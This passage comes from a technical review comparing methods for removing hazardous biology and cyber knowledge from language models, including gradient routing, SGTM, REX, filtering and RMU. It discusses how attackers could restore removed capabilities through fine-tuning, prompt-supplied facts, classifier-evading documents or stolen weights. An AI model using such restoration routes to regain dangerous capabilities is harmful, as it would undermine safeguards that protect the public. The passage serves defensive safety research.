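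Shilov and colleagues directly measured the gradients that new stories produced in a trained bilingual model without any masking, and divided the size of each part's gradient by the size of its parameters. Spanish stories mainly updated the module, and English stories mainly updated the core. The module also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. The researchers regard this as confirmation of absorption.

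In the same measurements, the core received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly stronger from English. The leakage was tiny, even though updates of this size from hidden Spanish stories should have taught the core a good deal of Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. This model had also trained with perfect labels and its module had already specialised, so the measurements don't show that a module can specialise while many of the labels are missing.

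Roland and colleagues also attribute GRAM's result to absorption, but they list as an open question whether direct investigation would support this explanation. One way to test it would be to compare two runs that differ only in whether the modules are on for unlabelled virology data. If absorption is responsible, the core should learn much more virology with the modules off.

### Whether routing is better than filtering

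Some people rank gradient routing above filtering because of these results. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that there is no reason for a model to store a dangerous fact twice if the module always supplies it. He cites the first experiment on stories about trees, where routing and deletion raised the loss on those stories by about 0.5 when half of them were labelled, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. He adds that the module must be large enough to hold the knowledge, or the rest of the model will store some of it.

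A commenter on Nardo's post objected that this method makes the model worse at everything else, which leading companies care about, and that the tests used a very small model. Another expected the layers before the module to learn some of the knowledge too, and gave about a 63% chance that the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour to a significant degree. That worry is reasonable, because the training signal from unlabelled text passes back through the module to earlier layers. The low leakage in SGTM, which came out three months later, is evidence against it, at least for small models and for Spanish.

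The pattern of errors may matter more than their number. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. hid labels at random, so the hidden text resembled the labelled text, and a module trained on the labelled text was well suited to both. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as virology in a forum post or in another language. The module may not react to these either, and the core would then learn from them. Someone could even write such documents deliberately to get the knowledge into the core. The Wikipedia experiment has more natural errors, but nobody was trying to evade its classifier.

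Routing also has drawbacks that a loss score doesn't measure. Roland and colleagues expect building GRAM into a commercial training system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Absorption needs labelled examples of the dangerous text, so the developer has to train on material that a filter would discard.

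## Whether the capability can be restored, and what deletion guarantees

Most of the scores so far describe a model just after its developer deleted something from it. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and some of the capability may then return. How much this matters depends on what "gone" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims:

1. The model doesn't show the capability. It fails virology questions asked in the usual way.
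2. The remaining weights don't hold the capability, even in a form the model can't currently use.
3. Teaching the capability again costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.
4. No user can get the dangerous result with the model's help.

Benchmarks such as WMDP measure only the knowledge that appears in a model's answers. To check whether the weights still contain virology knowledge, a researcher can train the model on text about other subjects. If its virology score rises a lot, most of that knowledge must have been there already. Retraining on virology text measures how much training the model needs to learn the subject, provided that a model trained on data without virology gets the same text for comparison. No test of the weights can show what users will achieve, since they can supply information of their own.

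### Retraining on a small sample

Roland and colleagues retrained their children's-story models briefly on 128 passages from each forgotten topic. These are the compute ratios on those topics:

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a frozen base | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

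The filtered models were never trained on stories about these topics, so their gain of 0.09 is how much a model new to the topics learns from the sample. GRAM gained the same amount, so retraining gave no evidence that its core contained hidden knowledge of the topics.

The adapters ended lowest, but their base was already worse at every kind of story, so the low score doesn't show that they are harder to retrain. DEMix, which had learned poorly overall, rose only from 0.26 to 0.30.

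After retraining, MaxEnt, the post-hoc unlearning method, recovered almost to the level of the ordinary model. However, about half of its final lead over filtering existed before retraining, because MaxEnt had removed less of the capability. Its scores are also uncertain by 0.05 or 0.06 either way, so the stories alone are only moderate evidence that MaxEnt hides knowledge.

GRAM's result depends on how much the core is allowed to learn from the special topics. After retraining, the model scored 0.78 when the core had learned from none of the batches on those topics, and 0.97, about the same as MaxEnt, when it had learned from all of them. Retraining added only 0.08 or 0.09 in each case, so the model that ended at 0.97 had kept most of its ability on the topics, which an ordinary test before retraining would have shown.

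The contrast is clearer in the 800-million-parameter models. Roland and colleagues retrained these on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed field, roughly 1.3% of the field's original training text, and kept each model's best result. Filtering, GRAM and the adapters all resisted the retraining well. MaxEnt had scored low on the removed fields, but retraining brought it nearly back to the level of the ordinary model. Models that had never learned the subject improved much less from the same sample, so MaxEnt must have left most of the knowledge in the weights.

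### Why larger models seem harder to retrain

Roland and colleagues retrained models at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters on the same 0.5 million tokens. Retraining restored much of the removed capability in the small models. As the models grew, the score after retraining fell towards the score before retraining. This happened with GRAM and the adapters as well as with filtering.

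Roland and colleagues point out that this is partly because the sample was the same size for every model, while the original training text grew with the model. The smallest model's original run included about 2.4 million tokens from each special field, and the largest model's included about 250 million. The sample was therefore more than a fifth of the field's text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Even if large and small models learned equally well from each document, the larger one would make up less of its shortfall.

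The fixed sample is the right test of what someone with only a few documents could do. But the virology papers in this experiment came from a public library, so a determined person could use more than 0.5 million tokens. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly with much more text or compute. A second series, in which the sample grows in proportion to the original data, would show whether large models really are harder to retrain.

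### How much text it takes to catch up

Instead of fixing the sample, a researcher can keep training until the removed knowledge is back and count the text this took. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues did this with their Wikipedia models, using equal amounts of biology and other text. They stopped counting when a model's loss on biology reached that of an ordinary model trained on everything:

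| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). To relearn biology, the SGTM model therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had originally learned from, while the model unlearned with RMU needed about a tenth. This is the most direct evidence that restoring a capability removed with its module can take about as much training as teaching one that was never there.

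SGTM's small lead over the weak filter shouldn't count for much, because the SGTM model was worse at general topics when retraining began and so had more to make up. Shilov and colleagues also retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched the SGTM model on general topics. In the later stages, the SGTM model and the weakly filtered model made the same progress.

All of these models have 254 million parameters, and their capability is measured by loss on encyclopedia articles. A model could probably answer many dangerous questions well before its loss on the whole subject caught up, so 92 million tokens is not an estimate of how many tokens an attacker would need.

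### What the tests of 2024 found

Roland and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) as showing that fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what an unlearning method suppressed.

Deletion did not clearly resist retraining better than other methods. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues retrained their small story models on 64 of the forgotten stories about trees and forests. When every such story had been labelled, filtering them out of the original training data resisted retraining best. Their own deletion method, Expand, Route, Ablate, ended with a higher loss on the forgotten stories than the unlearning method RMU, but its model was also worse at stories in general. After they corrected for this, the two methods were equally easy to reverse.

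When some of the labels were missing, deletion resisted retraining better than any of the other methods, including filtering. With full labels, combining RMU with neuron deletion worked better against retraining than either did alone. REX later combined the same two steps.

Cloud and colleagues' larger virology model still had a raised loss on virology after retraining on two documents. They had no filtered model of that size to retrain the same way, so the result doesn't show whether the knowledge was hard to teach again.

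### REX after ordinary instruction tuning

Developers usually tune a pretrained model on instructions and answers before releasing it, and people who download open models often tune them again. Jin and colleagues tested whether this tuning brings back hazardous knowledge by training every model on the same 250 million tokens of instruction data, leaving out the life-science parts of the collection.

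For biosecurity on Qwen3.5, the RMU model's WMDP accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while the REX model's rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. The original model scored 83.2%. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, the RMU model had about 92% of the original's accuracy and the REX model about 31%.

However, Jin and colleagues got the REX figure by putting the copied experts back, tuning the full model, and then deleting the copies. This suits a developer who does all the tuning before release, but someone who downloads the excised model doesn't have the copies and can only tune what is left. When Jin and colleagues tuned the excised model without the copies, its WMDP accuracy rose to 63.0%.

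The table gives WMDP accuracy for all six settings. The last column is the lowest score after tuning among the unlearning methods that had not ruined the model:

| Model and domain | Excised, before tuning | Full model tuned, then excised | Excised model tuned | Lowest unlearning method, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
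| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

Even when only the excised model is tuned, REX stays 4 to 13 points below the best unlearning method in five settings and ties it in the sixth. So deletion adds some lasting removal, but less than the main comparison suggests.

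The order of the steps also favours REX in that comparison. REX deletes the experts after the tuning, whereas Jin and colleagues applied the unlearning methods before it. A developer could just as easily tune the original model first and apply RMU last, which would probably give a score much lower than 78.3% at release. Jin and colleagues don't report results for this order.

Most of the rise from 32.4% to 63.0% must have come from knowledge that was still in the excised model, because the tuning data had no life-science section and the same tuning raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than a point. The excised model had scored 62.9% after the deletion and before the RMU cleanup, so ordinary tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the earlier steps. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern in biosecurity, scoring 64.3% before the cleanup and 64.6% after tuning. In the other four settings,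 the tuned model stayed 7 to 15 points below its score before the cleanup.

This also shows that a test of the activations can be weak evidence that a capability is gone. Li and colleagues' classifiers found almost no trace of the right answers inside models treated with RMU. Jin and colleagues used different models, but in theirs, ordinary tuning reversed most of RMU's effect on biosecurity.

Jin and colleagues explain that the copies help during tuning because the router keeps sending them hazardous text, so whatever the model learns from that text goes into experts that the developer will delete. The tuning data probably contained little such text. But text about neighbouring subjects may also go to the copies, and as long as they handle it well, training will do little to repair the experts that the cleanup scrambled.

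Tuning with the copies in place slightly lowers general performance. MMLU was up to 1.2 points lower than when the excised model was tuned directly, perhaps because the other experts had become slightly dependent on the copies.

Jin and colleagues didn't retrain any model on biosecurity or cybersecurity text, so their results don't show how much training it would take to teach the hazardous knowledge again. They also didn't take the finished public model, which scores 42.8%, and tune it a second time as a downloader might. The 63.0% is the nearest available estimate for an open release, but someone trying to restore the capability would use more relevant text.

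### When the user supplies the missing information

A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt, without changing the weights. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that every method of removing knowledge is vulnerable to this. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as having shown the weakness in filtered models, and they expect SGTM to share it. Shilov and colleagues recommend removal as one of several layers of protection.

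The weakness arises because the second premise of the case for deletion requires the model's general abilities to survive, including reading a document, summarising it and applying it to a new case. The better the rest of the model works, the more it can do with a paper that someone pastes in. A model connected to a search engine might even find the paper itself.

Deletion still removes facts that an attacker could use. To restore them, a user has to know which facts are missing, find them and recognise whether they are right, which a beginner may not be able to do. One way to study how much protection this gives would be to give a full, an excised and a filtered model the same harmless textbook chapter and compare how much each improves on questions about it. If the excised model improved more than the filtered one, it had probably kept some knowledge that the chapter made usable again.

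A very capable model might also work out from general biology some of what it never read, without any help from the prompt. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at a removed field than smaller ones. So even if a model were identical after deletion to one trained on filtered data, deletion would not guarantee that the model couldn't help someone who wants to do harm.

### Open releases and hosted services

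If a developer publishes a model file without the module, no prompt, setting or edit can bring the module back. A user who wants the capability has to retrain the model, so the only protection is the cost of retraining. The developer can't see who retrains the model or withdraw the file, so any estimate of that cost has to account for training getting cheaper for as long as people use the model.

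Ordinary users of a hosted service can't access the weights, so they can't retrain the model unless the provider sells fine-tuning. In that case, the provider can inspect the training data. But the module still exists, so the protection depends on how well the provider controls who can turn it on. A configuration error, a stolen password or poor customer vetting could give someone the full capability without any retraining. Anyone who steals the full weights also gets it.

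Hiding the copied experts from the router works as well as deleting them from the file. Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on two excised cybersecurity models, and WMDP accuracy differed by less than half a point.

Roland and colleagues expect this kind of control to resist jailbreaks better than refusal training. A prompt cannot turn on a module in GRAM, but with REX the provider has to hide the copied experts from the router on every public request.

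A cautious provider could combine the two arrangements by keeping a copy with the module deleted on its public servers and the full model on a separate, restricted system. Someone who broke into the public servers would then not get the module. The provider would have to store and run two copies of most of the weights, which loses part of the saving from using modules, but it would still need only one training run.

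Anthropic doesn't yet use GRAM in production, and how to instruction-tune such a model is still an open problem. The REX results suggest that a developer should try tuning the model with the modules on, then delete them and measure general performance again.

### The guarantees, premise by premise

In this table, a guarantee is something that follows from the design without an experiment:

| Premise | What deletion guarantees | What it does not guarantee | Main evidence |
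|---|---|---|---|
| The capability sits in the module | The module's own parameters no longer affect the output | That the other weights hold none of the capability | GRAM gained no more from retraining than filtered models did. REX's excised Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 63.0% on WMDP without any life-science section in the tuning data |
| The rest of the model works as well without it | With an adapter on a frozen base, an exact return to that base | That the base is as good as an ordinary model, or that adjacent fields are unharmed | GRAM's core came within 0.02 of filtering. REX's adjacent subjects fell by 15 to 23 points |
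| The rest of the model cannot do the task | With a base that never saw the target text, no more ability than a filtered model has | That general knowledge, missed documents or facts in the prompt are not enough for the task | GRAM scored 0.77 on forgotten story topics and filtering 0.78 |
| Nobody can cheaply restore the capability | In an open release, nobody can switch the module back on | That retraining is expensive, or that a hosted provider keeps control of the switch | SGTM needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up, as strict filtering did, and RMU needed 13 million. Nobody has retrained REX on target text |
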